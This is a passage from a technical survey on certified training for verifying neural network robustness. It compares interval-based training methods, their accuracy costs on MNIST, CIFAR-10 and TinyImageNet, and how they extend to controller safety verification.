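| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

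At the smaller radius, the network with the highest certified accuracy has interval bounds about 30 times too wide. A modern verifier uses better bounds and splitting, so it can handle a network with loose intervals when the input set is small. At 8/255, the two networks with almost exact intervals have the highest certified accuracy. A larger input set therefore seems to require a network that is simpler to bound, and such a network classifies fewer images correctly. With SABR, tightness depends mainly on the radius λε of the small box, so a smaller λ can recover some accuracy.

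Architecture also affects tightness, which before training falls with the square root of width and much faster with depth. Mao and colleagues used intervals to train networks of 3 to 13 layers and found that the share of training images that could be certified peaked at seven layers. The share kept rising with width, but by diminishing amounts.

One reason is that a narrow layer has to mix many inputs. Mao and colleagues analyse random affine layers that compress a large number of inputs to k values and then expand them again. For k = 100, their formulas imply that the true ranges widen about eightfold on average, while the interval ranges widen about 64-fold. Making networks two or four times wider raised certified accuracy on test images in all but one comparison, by at most 1.2 percentage points.

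### The cost in accuracy

The most recent like-for-like comparison is by Kaulen and colleagues. They trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with four methods, gave each method the same tuning budget, and verified the results using α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN's linear bounds for the output. Each method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, and the table shows one of the best compromises each method achieved in each setting.

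| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255: accuracy | Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: accuracy | Certified | TinyImageNet, 1/255: accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 71.4% | 55.5% | 51.0% | 35.4% | 32.1% | 21.6% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% | 60.9% | 52.5% | 34.4% | 30.8% | 22.2% |
| SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 35.0% | 40.6% | 28.9% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 35.3% | 39.8% | 30.7% |

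With ordinary training, this architecture reaches 91.3% on CIFAR-10 and 48.0% on TinyImageNet, according to *CTBENCH*. The best two methods are therefore less accurate by roughly 10 points at radius 2/255 and 37 at 8/255. At 8/255, newer methods certify no more images than well-tuned IBP training, although they classify a few more correctly. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

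The figures are also somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's practice of tuning on the test images. When they tuned on separate images instead, the results were almost always worse. Differences between methods can be smaller than the effect of tuning. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues report 28.2% certified accuracy for their new method, the best in their comparison, but the older MTL-IBP reached 30.7% with better tuning, at about the same ordinary accuracy.

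To see what certified training gains in return for this accuracy, *CTBENCH* compares it with adversarial training under the same verifier, MN-BaB. EDAC is a stronger form of adversarial training than PGD. The column "Survived attack" gives the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which no attack found a counterexample.

| Setting | Training | Accuracy | Survived attack | Proved |
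|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | EDAC | 99.5% | 95.0% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | MTL-IBP | 98.7% | 94.6% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | EDAC | 89.2% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | EDAC | 79.0% | 42.5% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | EDAC | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 36.0% | 28.5% | 27.7% |

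"About 0%" means that the verifier proved none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are a small sample, and a verifier that could prove 26% of all images would still prove none of ten random ones about 5% of the time. But all ten adversarially trained networks in the comparison gave the same result, so the true share of provable images is probably low for each. Ordinary training is unlikely to do better, since on MNIST, ordinarily trained networks had more unstable neurons than adversarially trained ones, which had up to three times as many as networks trained with intervals.

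After certified training, hardly any images remain undecided. At 8/255, only 0.6% of images survive an attack but have no proof, so over-approximation error explains almost none of the missing proofs. The other images without a proof are misclassified or have real counterexamples. Certified training thus replaces a network that the verifier can't analyse with one it can, but the new network makes many more mistakes.

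*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict this. On CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN methods achieved 94% certification for PGD-trained networks "at small perturbations", but negligible certification for IBP-trained ones. Both findings can hold if the radii in *Veriphi* were much smaller, because few neurons are then unstable and an ordinary verifier succeeds without help from training. The IBP network in *Veriphi* also reached only 78% certified accuracy on MNIST, compared with 94% to 98% in *CTBENCH*, which may reflect less tuning. The result is weak evidence about larger input sets.

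### Why a tighter relaxation can train a worse network

Training with tighter relaxations often produces worse networks than training with interval bounds, even though interval bounds are the loosest in common use. *CTBENCH* attributes the main explanation to Jovanović and colleagues (2022), who found that tighter relaxations can make the loss discontinuous and overly sensitive to small changes in the weights.

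A network with one ReLU shows how a jump can arise. Let

y = x − ReLU(x − t),

where x ranges over [−1, 1] and t is a trainable constant close to zero. The true maximum of y is t. The neuron's input runs from −1 − t to 1 − t. An upper bound on y needs the neuron's lower line, and CROWN's usual rule gives that line a slope of 1 if t ≤ 0 and a slope of 0 if t > 0. In the first case, the bound is x − (x − t) = t, which is exact. In the second, it is 1.

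A tiny increase in t can therefore move the bound from 0 to 1. On the side where the bound is 1, small changes in t don't affect it, so the gradient doesn't show that a somewhat smaller t would make the bound exact. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 1 on both sides, which is looser but has no jump. Optimising the slope would remove the jump here but add computation to every training step.

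The other explanation concerns how training changes the weights. Mao and colleagues found that training methods that don't use interval bounds barely increase propagation tightness. A relaxation that is already fairly accurate pushes the network less towards simplicity, so the trained network may be too hard to verify.

The size of the input set affects which relaxation works better for training. COLT, which uses zonotopes, certifies more inputs than IBP training at radius 2/255 and fewer at 8/255. Similarly, in Kaulen and colleagues' results, CROWN-IBP is clearly ahead of IBP at 2/255 and about level or slightly behind at 8/255. The settings their tuning selected also tended to keep CROWN's bounds until the end of training at the smaller radius, and to switch almost entirely to intervals at the larger one. So tighter relaxations don't always train worse networks. Their disadvantage appears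 mainly with larger input sets, and poor tuning had hidden some of their value.

### From image boxes to an operating range

The MNIST result is the best evidence here that training can make larger input sets manageable. At radius 0.3, the verifier verifies about 94% of the test images. On the ordinarily trained network that Salman and colleagues tested, a mixed-integer solver verified 6% at radius 0.05, which is one sixth as large. The architectures differ, but a gap this large is hard to explain by architecture alone.

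However, MNIST is an unusually favourable case. Most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a network that first rounded each pixel to one or the other would ignore most changes of 0.3. This wouldn't work for colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 8/255 lets each value vary over at most 6.3% of its scale, and even at that radius certified training reduces the network's accuracy by more than a third.

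It is unclear how much of that lost performance is avoidable. The task itself is probably not the only cause, since EDAC's 79% accuracy and 42.5% survival rate at 8/255 suggest that the same architecture can be both more accurate and more robust, though attacks may have missed some counterexamples. The existence theorems for intervals also allow for better networks but provide no practical way to train them.

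SortNet, an architecture that doesn't use ReLU, has already exceeded the ceiling of about 35% certified accuracy at 8/255. Its output can never change by more than its input does. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, it reaches 40.4% at 8/255, while the best ReLU network reaches 35.8% with similar ordinary accuracy. At 2/255, however, SortNet is about eight points behind. The ceiling is therefore partly due to ReLU networks and the methods used to train them.

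Some of the difficulty seems to come from the images themselves. In *CTBENCH*, 452 of the 10,000 MNIST test images were not verified at radius 0.3 under any of six training methods. If failures had been independent across methods, the expected number would have been close to zero. The same pattern appeared with other architectures and datasets.

Certified training could be more useful for controllers, which have few inputs and whose safety properties can hold over a whole operating range. Boxes that span the same fraction of each input's range as those at 8/255 would split a five-input range into 16 pieces per side, or about a million in total. If training made each piece provable with a single quickly computed enclosure, a verifier could cover the whole range without further splitting. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026)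 applies set-based training to a related problem by simultaneously training and verifying a network that serves as a barrier certificate, a function whose values separate the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. The accuracy losses measured on photographs may not carry over to such networks, which have far fewer inputs and a different task.
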